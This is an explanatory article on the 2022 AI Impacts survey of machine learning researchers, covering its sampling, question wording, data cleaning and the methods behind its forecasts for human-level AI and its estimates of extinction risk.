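# The 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

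## The survey, its predecessor and the terms it uses

The 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI was a poll of machine learning researchers about the future of their field. AI Impacts, a research group based in Berkeley, California, ran it by email between 12 June and 3 August 2022 and received 738 responses, some of them partial. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do everything that human workers do, when AI could do particular tasks such as folding laundry, and how good or bad AI would be for humanity in the long run. The survey's best-known result is that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. The questionnaire's example of such an outcome was human extinction.

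Katja Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the survey. Grace co-founded AI Impacts and leads its research, according to TIME's *Katja Grace*, a short profile from 2024. Zach Stein-Perlman and John Salvatier worked with Weinstein-Raun on the analysis. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had encouraged the project, and the team expected it to fund the work. FTX then went bankrupt and the team never received the money, according to the acknowledgements in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the main results page.

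### The 2016 survey and the case for repeating it

Most of the questionnaire came, nearly unchanged, from a survey that Grace and four co-authors, from AI Impacts, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and Yale, ran in May and June 2016. They surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of 352 of them. It was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods that Grace wrote in October 2025.

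*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 earlier surveys on when human-level AI would arrive, the first published in 1972. These surveys defined human-level AI differently, so their forecast dates can't be compared directly to show how expert opinion changed.

The 2016 results showed how much the wording of a question matters. The survey asked some respondents when machines would outdo people at every task, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years. It asked others the similar question of when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% only after 122 years. Because wording can shift the answer by 77 years, comparing surveys with different wording reveals very little about whether researchers have changed their minds, so the best remedy is to repeat the original wording.

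Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, advanced quickly between the first survey and 2022, giving researchers plenty of reasons to change their minds. In July 2019 Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University published Pluribus, a program that beat top human players at Texas hold 'em poker. In March 2020 DeepMind published Agent57, which beat the human benchmark on a standard set of Atari video games. A few months later OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a new task when given a few examples of it.

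The survey closed almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Respondents had seen six years of rapid technical progress, but they gave their estimates before AI became a subject of everyday public argument and before the well-publicised open letters on AI risk of 2023. The survey is therefore a useful baseline for judging how the events of the following year affected expert opinion.

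### The 2019 survey

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had both worked on the 2016 survey, joined five others to run a follow-up in September and October 2019. They wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 replied. A technical error had dropped some questions for part of the sample, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. They excluded people who had skipped the forecasting questions or given unusable answers, which left 296 responses for the forecasts. The results came out in June 2022, days before AI Impacts opened its own survey.

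When Zhang and colleagues questioned researchers they had not contacted before, they changed the earlier definition of human-level AI and test for when AI had accomplished a single task.

| | 2016 and 2022 surveys | 2019 survey, newly contacted researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the target | High-level machine intelligence | Human-level machine intelligence |
| Share of work | Every task | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks |
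| Standard to beat | Human workers | The median person paid to do the task |
| Cost | Machines must also be cheaper | No condition |
| When a single task counts | One of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year | Someone has done it and made it public |

The 2019 definition is easier to meet on almost every row. If machines outperformed the ordinary paid worker at 95% of economically relevant tasks, at great expense, and failed at the rest, they would meet the 2019 definition but fall well short of the 2016 one.

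This makes the main comparison hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues re-analysed the 2016 data with their own statistical method and got even odds by 2058. Their new respondents in 2019, who were given the easier target, gave 2060. Zhang and colleagues took the similar dates as a sign that opinion was stable, and it may have been. But an easier target should produce an earlier date, so researchers may have grown more cautious, with the easier target hiding the change. Respondents may also have paid little attention to the details of either definition.

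The change to the single-task questions was reasonable, because anyone can check whether a laboratory has done something and announced it, whereas whether a laboratory could do it within a year is a matter of judgement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the change made the 2016 and 2019 dates harder to compare, since a task becomes feasible before anyone achieves it in public. If the 2019 date for public achievement was earlier than the 2016 date for feasibility, researchers must have become more optimistic about that task, but if it was later, the difference might reflect only the time that respondents expected to pass between feasibility and achievement.

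The team kept the original definition for one group, the 352 people who had answered in 2016. It wrote to all of them again, received 84 replies, and could match 49 of those to the same person's earlier answers. These 49 people form a matched panel, a group that answers the same questions twice, so differences between the two sets of answers can't come from having sampled different people. The panel's year of even odds moved later, from 2062 to 2076. This is slight evidence for the more cautious reading above, but with only 49 people the shift was not statistically significant.

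In mid-2022 there was a large 2019 sample with new wording and a tiny one with the old wording. AI Impacts objected to using the 2019 survey as the sequel to the 2016 one, writing that the altered definitions made much of the data not directly comparable, given how strongly framing had affected answers before. A new sample of several hundred people answering the 2016 questions could fill the gap. Grace made the new survey "as similar to the 2016 one as practical", with a couple of additions, including two questions about human extinction.

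### Tasks and occupations

The survey defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point at which people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

Folding a jumper is a task, while shop assistant is an occupation that also involves answering questions about sizes and dealing with returns. HLMI requires machines to outperform people at every task, and FAOL requires them to do so at every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) points out that an occupation seems to be either a complex task or a set of tasks, so a world with HLMI should already have FAOL or be close to it. Yet respondents in all three published waves put the two events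 more than sixty years apart.

For both definitions, the questionnaire asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so a robot shop assistant would count even if no shop ever bought one. It also asked them to ignore any part of a job for which being human is an advantage in itself, and gave the example of being accepted as a jury member. For HLMI, respondents also had to assume that human scientific activity continues without major disruption, so anyone who expected a world war to halt research in the 2030s had to set that expectation aside.

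This definition is more demanding than those in earlier surveys. Grace and her co-authors adapted their 2016 definition from one by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had asked about a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Replacing "most" with "every", and "as well as" with "better and more cheaply", means the milestone would be reached later. Grace and her co-authors noted in their paper on the 2016 survey that older surveys should predict earlier dates for this reason alone. People still confuse the two definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording to the HLMI forecasts of the later surveys, which makes those forecasts look like predictions of a much less capable machine.

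### Median and mean

The survey's results are given as medians in some places and means in others, and for the questions about risk the difference is large. If five researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, 0%, 5%, 15% and 50%, the median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is the sum divided by five, 14%. If the highest answer were 90% instead of 50%, the mean would rise to 22% but the median would still be 5%.

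Neither figure is more correct than the other. The median is the middle researcher's answer, however extreme the others are. The mean includes every answer, so a few very worried people can raise it a good deal. A third kind of summary is the share of people whose answers reach some threshold. In the example, two of the five, or 40%, gave at least 10%. The well-known 48% is also a share of people, but it is easy to misread as a probability.

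When each person divides 100% among several outcomes, the mean answers for those outcomes add up to 100%, but the median answers may not.

The headline dates come from an average of the respondents' forecasts. Each respondent's answers imply a curve, which gives the probability that machines will have reached the milestone by any given year, and the aggregate forecast is the mean of those curves. If five people's curves stand at 5%, 20%, 45%, 85% and 95% for the year 2050, the aggregate stands at 50%, and 2050 becomes the reported date. The 2026 review loosely calls such a date a "median estimate", but it is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the date the middle respondent would have chosen.

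### Where the results appeared, and the later waves

Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, posted a page or so of preliminary findings on 4 August, the day after the survey closed, with a link to the anonymised data. The fuller results page carries the same date, and AI Impacts kept revising it until 26 May 2023. AI Impacts had still not worked out an aggregate forecast for FAOL by then, so while these two pages were the only reports, readers had only the earlier of the survey's two dates for human-level AI. Both pages carried a warning about this. Grace later conceded that the 2022 post was "terse", and thought that thin description of the methods might have helped misunderstandings to spread.

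Peer review took more than three years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) appeared as a preprint in January 2024 with the results of the next wave. The final version, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, reports on the 2022 and 2023 surveys together, and its author list includes Stein-Perlman and Salvatier from the 2022 team. Grace responded to complaints about the delay by saying that the same journal had already published the near-identical 2016 survey, so reviewers had in effect examined the method, and that findings of this kind lose interest while they wait. The first point is fair for the questionnaire, but it does not cover the 2022 data or their analysis, which journalists were quoting well before any referee had approved them. The published figures still differ slightly, as the results page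 gives 2059 as the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving and the journal paper gives 2060.

AI Impacts ran the next wave fourteen months later, in October 2023. It kept almost all the questions and widened the pool from two publication venues to six, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. The survey had 2,778 respondents, nearly four times as many as in 2022. To check whether the wider pool could explain changes in the answers between years, Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the four added venues with those from the original two and found that they held similar opinions.

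A fourth wave followed in 2024. In her FAQ of 31 October 2025, Grace described its results as "coming soon". In March 2026 the creator of a Manifold prediction market on the outcome, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), said they would extend the deadline because the results were still not out. The results had not appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 wave is the most recent with published answers.

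## What was repeated from 2016 and what was changed

The 2022 survey kept almost all of the 2016 questions and again sampled researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML. But by then several times as many people were publishing there, and most of them could not have been in the 2016 sample.

### Who received the survey

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who published at the 2015 meetings of the two conferences, and 352 replied. In 2022, AI Impacts started with a list of everyone who published at the 2021 meetings. Another team was preparing a survey, so AI Impacts divided the list at random between the two projects. It looked for email addresses in conference papers, other public data, and the records of the 2016 and 2019 surveys. It reached about 4,271 people, and 738 of them answered at least part of the questionnaire.

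| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2015 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 |
| Share of authors approached | All | A random half |
| People contacted | 1,634 | About 4,271 |
| Responses | 352 | 738 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% |
| Stated length | 12 minutes | Around 15 minutes |

Splitting the list made the sample smaller but did not harm the comparison with 2016. Because the split was random, the researchers AI Impacts kept for its survey should have held much the same opinions as those assigned to the other one.

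The response rate fell only slightly from 2016, but the 738 respondents include people who did not finish the survey. Grace and colleagues report in their 2025 journal paper that 536 respondents (73%) finished, compared with 95% in the 2023 survey. Those 536 are about 13% of the people contacted. People who did not answer may have held different views, which would cause non-response bias.

### Random assignment of questions

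The 2022 questionnaire is 42 pages long when printed, but each respondent saw only a small part of it, so AI Impacts could tell them it would take around 15 minutes. Most blocks of questions are numbered, from "1 of 7" to "7 of 7", and blocks with the same number appear to have been alternatives.

Some respondents first estimated when HLMI would arrive. Others estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and only then gave dates for FAOL. Respondents next answered questions about whether technological progress would speed up after HLMI. In the outcome question, they then divided 100% among five long-run results of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The fourth set of questions covered one of three topics: the causes of AI progress, progress in the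 respondent's own research area, or disagreements about AI. After that, respondents made forecasts for a few individual tasks from a list of 32 and answered questions about AI safety and themselves.

Respondents were also randomly assigned one of two framings for all questions about timing. Half were asked in how many years an event would reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance (the fixed-probabilities framing), and half were asked how probable the event was within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). Each person kept the same framing throughout, to limit confusion. The fixed-years framing produces later dates in practice, although in principle both should give the same forecast, since each covers three points on the same curve of probability against time. AI Impacts therefore used both in equal numbers and combined the answers.

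For HLMI, the last date in the fixed-years framing is 40 years away instead of 50. AI Impacts' results page for the earlier survey, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), describes this as a typo in the 2016 survey. AI Impacts deliberately kept it in 2022 because correcting it would have changed the question. Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2016 survey gives the years as 10, 25 and 50, which matches neither version in the questionnaire.

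Dividing people up in this way leaves few answers per question, as AI Impacts' published figures for 2016 show. An even split of 352 people among the three alternatives at the fourth step would give groups of about 117, and 118 people answered the question about misunderstandings of AI research. Respondents who got the block on the causes of progress saw a random three of its five questions, so each question should have had about 70 answers, and the actual numbers ran from 59 to 71. Individual tasks had even fewer answers because each person saw four of the 32. Only 24 people gave a forecast for the video game StarCraft II.

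In 2022 AI Impacts assigned the outcome question to everyone, and Grace and colleagues count 559 answers. Most of the other 179 respondents had probably left the survey before reaching it. The survey produced 461 usable forecasts for HLMI and 202 for FAOL, and 263 people answered the question about how much priority safety research should have. Only some respondents got the new questions about human extinction, and each of them saw one of the two. The general extinction question, about the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or something similarly severe, had 149 answers. The loss-of-control question, about the chance of that outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, had 162.

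The 2022 survey's total of 738 respondents is the wrong sample size for any single result. If 150 randomly chosen people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 points for 559 people. A comparison between two surveys is less precise because both have sampling error. The question about the priority of safety research had 167 answers in 2016 and 263 in 2022, so a share near one half would have to change by about 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

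Respondents in these small groups did not choose their topics. The 149 people who answered the general extinction question were still taking the survey at that point and were randomly assigned the question, so there is no reason to think they were more interested in extinction than the other respondents who got that far.

### The two questionnaires side by side

AI Impacts wrote on its results page that it had made a small number of changes to the 2016 questions and that a list was "forthcoming". The page still had that note in November 2026. Readers can build the list themselves by comparing the published 2022 questionnaire with AI Impacts' copy of the earlier one, the *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. This works for the wording but not for the rules that decided which respondents saw which questions, because the 2022 document omits those rules and the 2016 one includes only some of them.

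Most of the text is identical. AI Impacts repeated the definitions of HLMI and FAOL, the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, the four occupations, the five outcomes and the 32 tasks. It also repeated a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why advanced AI might be dangerous, and the definition of AI safety research with its four examples. The differences are these:

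| Item | 2016 questionnaire | 2022 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Period for the falling cost of computer hardware | "Over the last 10 years" | "Over the last n years" |
| Note on the task of playing all Atari games | Some games "have posed problems" for a type of game-playing program | They "initially posed problems" |
| Note on the task of learning to sort numbers | Neural Turing Machines, a type of network, "have not been able to do this" | The original ones "could not do this" |
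| Region of undergraduate study | No question | One new question |
| Human extinction | No question | Two new questions |
| Privacy | A promise of confidentiality | A promise of anonymity in a public dataset |
| Reward | $250 for every tenth person | No mention |

The hardware question is the only repeated question whose own wording changed. Respondents read that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 20 and estimated how much less AI would have progressed if the cost had fallen by only a factor of 5. The 2022 survey changed the period from "10" years to "n" years, presumably because a twentyfold fall no longer described the latest decade well, but this meant respondents no longer knew what period they were judging. The median answer rose from 50% less progress in 2016 to 60% less in 2022. The new wording may not be the reason, since the median for a question about training data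 rose by the same amount, from 40% to 50%, with no change in wording. Shifts of that size are not surprising with around 70 answers per question in 2016.

The edits kept the two notes accurate and left the tasks unchanged, but the new Atari note could have influenced answers slightly. "Initially posed problems" implies that programs have since overcome the difficulty, so a respondent who had not heard of DeepMind's Agent57 might have given an earlier date. AI Impacts left other, equally old notes unchanged. In 2022, the note on recognising an object from a single picture still described deep networks as "currently" often needing hundreds of examples, and cited papers from 2015. The note on assembling Lego used a robot from 2016 as context.

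The new question about region replaced a lot of manual work. In 2016, Grace and colleagues had collected such details from academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar profiles. The extinction questions are a larger addition, but in the 2022 document they come after all the repeated questions about AI. If respondents saw the questions in that order, the new ones can't have influenced the answers that AI Impacts wanted to compare with 2016. A reward could have affected who took part, and although the 2022 document has no line about one, that doesn't rule out an offer in the invitation email.

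Some questions changed in meaning although their wording stayed the same. "In 10 years" meant 2026 in the first survey and 2032 in the second. One task is to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish "today", and the journals' standards can change between surveys. The clearest case is the question about how much society should prioritise safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". If society gave safety research more priority in 2022 than in 2016, a researcher who wanted the same total effort in both years should have moved from "more" towards "about the same". A rise in the share answering "more" would then understate the change in opinion.

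### The matched panel

AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey, aiming to build a matched panel like the one from 2019. Where the earlier survey had assigned questions at random, these people got the same questions they had answered before instead of a new random selection. They also got some extra questions to match the 2019 survey, which made their questionnaire slightly longer.

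A new random selection of questions would have ruined the comparison for many repeat respondents. Someone who estimated the arrival of HLMI in the fixed-probabilities framing in 2016, but was given FAOL and the fixed-years framing in 2022, would probably have named a much later date without having changed their mind. Questions about single tasks would rarely have matched, because with four tasks drawn from 32, a person would have had only a one-in-eight chance of seeing any particular earlier task again.

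AI Impacts' results page gives no panel results, and the journal paper by Grace and colleagues compares separate samples. This gap matters because the panel could have been much larger than the 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues matched in 2019. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and the 2019 survey had 524 newly contacted ones, so AI Impacts may have had more than 800 people to write to. At the 2019 panel's response rate of 24%, about 200 would have replied, though not all of their replies would have been usable.

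A panel has weaknesses too. Some people stop answering, and they may differ from those who continue. Zhang and colleagues found that 14% of respondents to their panel survey had earned their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of nonrespondents. Researchers who studied in Asia tend to expect HLMI much sooner, so a panel that loses them will give dates that are too late for the group as a whole. It can still show how the remaining members' views changed, but it can't show anything about researchers who entered the field after it began.

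### Cleaning the answers

Some respondents gave impossible answers, which AI Impacts removed. Suppose, for example, that someone puts the chance of HLMI at 50% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years and 20% within 40 years. Anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20, so the probability can't fall as the period gets longer. The three numbers add up to 100%, which suggests that the respondent was dividing 100% among three separate periods.

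The same misunderstanding can also produce an answer that looks fine, such as 20%, 30% and 50%. AI Impacts therefore added a rule to also remove answers that added up to 100% if the same person had given falling probabilities on another question.

Grace and colleagues report that the team removed 92 answers from 38 people in the 2022 survey because the probabilities fell over time, and 27 answers from 16 people under the 100% rule. It also removed 79 incomplete answers and 21 that lacked a numerical probability or year. In total, it removed about 4% of the 5,218 answers about timing that it checked.

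The 2022 survey edited other answers instead of removing them. It deleted percentage signs, and if someone gave a calendar year instead of a number of years, it subtracted 2022, so "2033" became 11. It replaced "never" or "infinity" with the longest time any other respondent gave. Removing those answers would have excluded the most sceptical respondents and made the forecasts too early.

The rules miss anyone who misunderstood the question but never gave falling numbers. A person who answers 20%, 30% and 50%, meaning the chance in each of three separate periods, thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, but the data would show a 50% chance only after 40 years. Any such mistakes that remain therefore push the forecast later. They can't be counted, but there are probably not many, because only 38 of the 711 people whose answers the team checked gave falling probabilities. It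 is hard to tell whether the 2016 data were cleaned in the same way, because the published 2016 sample sizes are counts from before cleaning.

### Whether the survey is a replication

Two findings from 2016 held in 2022. In both surveys, respondents gave later dates in the fixed-years framing than in the fixed-probabilities framing, and later dates for FAOL than for HLMI. These findings are well suited to replication because each compares randomly assigned groups within a single survey, so AI Impacts could repeat the experiment on any set of researchers.

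Researchers should revise their forecasts as they learn more, so a difference between the 2022 and 2016 forecasts does not mean the earlier result was a fluke. For forecasts and opinions, the 2022 survey is a repeated cross-section, meaning that it puts the same questions to a new sample from a group defined the same way. It can show that the group's average opinion has moved, but not whether members changed their minds or people with other opinions joined.

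The population surveyed had grown quickly since 2016. AI Impacts contacted 4,271 people, about half of the full list, so the list must have had more than 8,500 names, over five times the 1,634 contacted in 2016. Even if all 1,634 had published at the two conferences again in 2021, they would have made up less than a fifth of the new population.

Growth on that scale can shift the average answer even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 100 researchers in 2016 each give some event a 5% chance, and that by 2022, 400 newcomers have joined them who each give it a 10% chance. If the original 100 keep their view, the average rises from 5% to 9%. Growth can also hide a change of opinion. If the original 100 had all gone up to 15% while the newcomers gave 2.5%, the average would still be 5%.

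The 2019 survey provides weak evidence of this. Zhang and colleagues' small panel moved its forecast much later, while new respondents, who were given an easier definition, forecast almost the same date as respondents had in 2016.

Newcomers change the average only if they differ in ways that affect their answers. Grace and colleagues found in 2016 that neither seniority nor number of citations predicted when a researcher expected HLMI, so an influx of younger people should not have moved that forecast by itself. Region did predict it: the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years for respondents who had studied in Asia and within 74 years for those who had studied in North America. If a larger share of authors in 2021 had studied in Asia, the overall forecast would have become earlier even if nobody had revised their view. The new question about region lets an analyst check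 this by comparing 2016 with 2022 separately for each region. Other differences are harder to measure. For example, someone who entered machine learning in 2020 may have done so because they already expected rapid progress.

Where the wording stayed the same, the surveys can be used to estimate how much average opinion among NeurIPS and ICML authors changed between 2016 and 2022, subject to sampling error and any difference in who chose to reply. The claim that "researchers became more worried" goes beyond this evidence if it means that individual people did. The extinction questions cannot be compared with 2016, and their first comparison is with 2023. The 2022 and 2023 surveys were only fourteen months apart, which left much less time for new people to enter the field, although AI Impacts also added four more venues in between.

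## The forecast for machines that can do every task

The combined forecast of the 2022 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 37 years, by 2059. The 2016 forecast was 2061, so the date had moved very little over six years of rapid progress in AI. The way AI Impacts phrased the question made a much larger difference to the answer.

### The question and its condition

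Some respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Others gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Both groups had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption".

AI Impacts did not define that phrase in the questionnaire, so respondents had to decide whether it covered a deep recession or a law restricting AI research. Whatever they decided, the condition makes the forecast earlier than an unconditional one would be. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2059 if science continues normally, but also sees a 20% chance of a disruption bad enough to rule it out by then. Their unconditional chance of HLMI by 2059 is 80% of 50%, or 40%.

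### How AI Impacts combined the answers

AI Impacts turned each person's three answers into a full curve by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. A gamma curve starts at 0% today and climbs towards 100%. It has two adjustable numbers, one that sets its shape and one that stretches it along the time axis.

Grace and colleagues chose these two numbers by least squares when they analysed the 2016 survey. They squared the gap between the curve and the respondent's answer at each of the three points, and picked the curve with the smallest total. AI Impacts fitted the 2022 curves the same way before averaging them into the aggregate forecast.

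An example with two hypothetical respondents shows how averaging the curves differs from averaging people's dates. Each respondent's curve follows the simplest kind of gamma curve, F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where t is years from now and m is the respondent's median, the point at which the curve reaches 50%. One respondent has a median of 10 years and the other 100.

| Years from now | Median of 10 years | Median of 100 years | Average of the two |
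|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 26 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 55 | 98% | 32% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 26 years, while the average of the two medians is 55 years. The method therefore gives the early forecaster much more influence over the combined date. Lowering that person's median from 10 years to 5 would bring the combined date forward by ten years, from 26 to 16, while lowering the late forecaster's median from 100 to 95 would bring it forward by only about six months. Even if the late forecaster said 1,000 years instead of 100, the combined date would be only 49 years away.

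This happens because nobody can give a probability below zero. Someone who expects HLMI in 1,000 years and someone who expects it in 10,000 both add almost nothing to the average probability for the next few decades, so the difference between them hardly affects it. Late forecasters have more influence on when the average reaches high probabilities. In the example, the average takes 232 years to reach 90%, while the early forecaster's probability reaches 90% in 33 years.

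Averaging the dates themselves would be worse. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the unprocessed answers to the same question in the 2023 survey. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years because a few people entered enormous numbers.

### Eight years shorter, or two years earlier

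The exact figure from the 2022 survey was 36.6 years. Both of AI Impacts' first reports described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, when it was 45 years. The subtraction is right, but it overstates how much opinion changed, because six of those eight years passed between the surveys. A researcher who gave 2061 as the date in both surveys would have gone from 45 years to 39 without any change of mind.

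The forecast date moved two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059. In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues give the 2022 survey's date as 2060 and describe the change as one year. They also give the 2022 forecast as 37 years, so the difference between 2059 and 2060 may just be rounding.

Either change is smaller than the differences between reasonable ways of summarising the same set of answers. The averaged curves from 2016 give 2061. Zhang and colleagues got 2058 from the same data with their own method. Grace and colleagues used 2057 when they compared their 2016 respondents with those of another survey that reported medians.

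Comparing the 2022 forecast with an unchanged date slightly understates how far expectations shifted, though. The 2016 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and by 2022 most of that period had passed without it. Someone who ruled out those early years but otherwise kept the 2016 forecast should have moved their 50% date a few years later. Relative to that later date, the 2022 respondents' forecast was earlier by somewhat more than two years.

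The combined forecast from 2022 gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2029, four years later than the equivalent date from 2016. The passage of time alone would push the date back in this way, so the change doesn't mean that researchers had become sceptical about rapid progress.

### The effect of the framing

Grace reported separate results for the two framings in her first post. The combined forecast reached 50% after 29 years among people who gave numbers of years, and after 46 years among people who gave percentages. Because people were randomly assigned to a framing, the 17-year gap can't come from a difference between the two groups' real opinions, except by chance.

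The contradiction is also visible in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated from 2023, before anyone has fitted a curve:

| Fixed-probabilities framing | Median answer | Fixed-years framing | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

In the left half of the table, HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. In the right half, it has a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40.

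Part of the explanation may be that the two framings make different answers easy to give. A researcher who doubts that HLMI will ever exist can write 5% in all three boxes of the fixed-years version. In the fixed-probabilities version, the same person is asked for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely, which suggests that there is one. This can't be the full explanation, because the framing also affects forecasts for ordinary tasks that few people think impossible.

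Grace and colleagues knew from earlier research on forecasting that the two framings produce different answers but found no clear guidance on which is more accurate, so they averaged over both. The resulting 37-year figure is almost exactly halfway between the two answers. It would be equally faithful to the data to say that researchers expected an even chance of HLMI by 2051 or by 2068, depending on how AI Impacts asked.

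The gap between the framings affects the comparison with 2016 much less, since both surveys used both framings in roughly equal numbers. But if 55% of respondents had received the fixed-years framing instead of 50%, the combined date would have been nearly a year later, a difference about as large as the whole change since 2016 in the journal paper. With a change this small, the safest conclusion is that the 2022 survey found no clear shift in the date.

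### Criticism of the curves and the averaging

Tom Adamczewski's examination of the method is the most thorough. It uses the 2023 data but also applies to 2022, because AI Impacts analysed both surveys in the same way. AI Impacts published the work on its site and recommended it in a December 2024 announcement, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

Adamczewski objected first to the gamma curves. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can pass through any two of a respondent's three points, but usually not all three. Least squares tends to fit two of them closely and the third poorly. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which cut the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to about one in 5,000. Least squares counts this as an error of about ten percentage points, the same as if the curve gave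 60% where the respondent said 50%.

He estimated informally that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He tried a different measure of error, which penalises mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily, and then a more flexible family of curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the combined forecast much. He did not fully understand why, but the average may have stayed steady because most of the original fits were acceptable.

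The choice of average matters more. AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, and Adamczewski preferred the median. Adding a third person to the earlier example, with a median of 30 years, shows the effect:

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three curves | 3 years | 28 years | 181 years |
| Median of the three curves | 5 years | 30 years | 100 years |

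The 50% dates nearly agree, but the median curve starts later and finishes much earlier. Adamczewski found this pattern in the real answers about HLMI, about full automation of labour and about every occupation he checked. The pattern supports the survey's 50% date but makes the 10% dates less secure, since they depend heavily on the small group who expect HLMI very soon. He had very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it because it gives the same result whether one combines people's probabilities or their years.

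A further objection is that a mean of probabilities barely changes when a small probability becomes a tiny one. If two people give 1% and 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric method here, because so many fitted curves sit at practically 0% or 100% that the result jumps to one extreme or the other. He estimated that for HLMI the ordinary mean behaves roughly as if nobody had given a probability below 10% or above 90%. Whether that is a fault depends on how much weight one gives to near-certain forecasts for the 2040s.

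Adamczewski's headline date for 2023 was 2073, while AI Impacts had reported 2047 for HLMI. The difference comes mainly from his decision to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pool the answers with equal weight, because respondents gave far later dates for FAOL. When he kept the two apart, his curve-fitting method and the original one produced similar 50% dates.

His practical reason for pooling the two dates was that a single figure would stop people choosing the one they liked. Of the seven academic works he found that quoted either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date. But pooling would also hide the gap between the dates, which is one of the survey's strangest results, and anyone who thinks the two questions describe different events would have no reason to combine the answers.

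Adamczewski's advice on presentation is easier to accept. AI Impacts' graphs show a narrow band around the combined forecast. This band represents uncertainty in the average due to sample size, but readers could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. In his pooled version, even the middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 chances ranging from 1% to 60%. The individual forecasts from 2022 were similarly scattered, and Grace observed that almost every combination of date and probability had a supporter.

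### The much earlier forecast of 2023

AI Impacts asked the HLMI question again in October 2023, with the same wording and both framings. The combined forecast from the 1,714 answers was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Date of a 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 45 | 37 | 24 |
| Date of a 50% chance | 2061 | 2059 or 2060 | 2047 |

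The 50% date moved by one or two years between 2016 and 2022, then by 12 or 13 years in the next fourteen months. In the second period, the passage of time explains almost none of the change in the number of years remaining.

Grace and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the difference. They used Yuen's test, which compares two averages after setting aside the most extreme answers at each end. This is useful when some people answer in thousands of years. If opinion had not changed, a difference this large would turn up about once in 10,000 attempts. The test covered only the fixed-probabilities framing, in which the forecast fell from 29 years to 17. The other half of the sample answered in the fixed-years framing, and their forecast also fell by twelve years, from 46 to 34. Even the later 2023 figure was below the combined figure for 2022.

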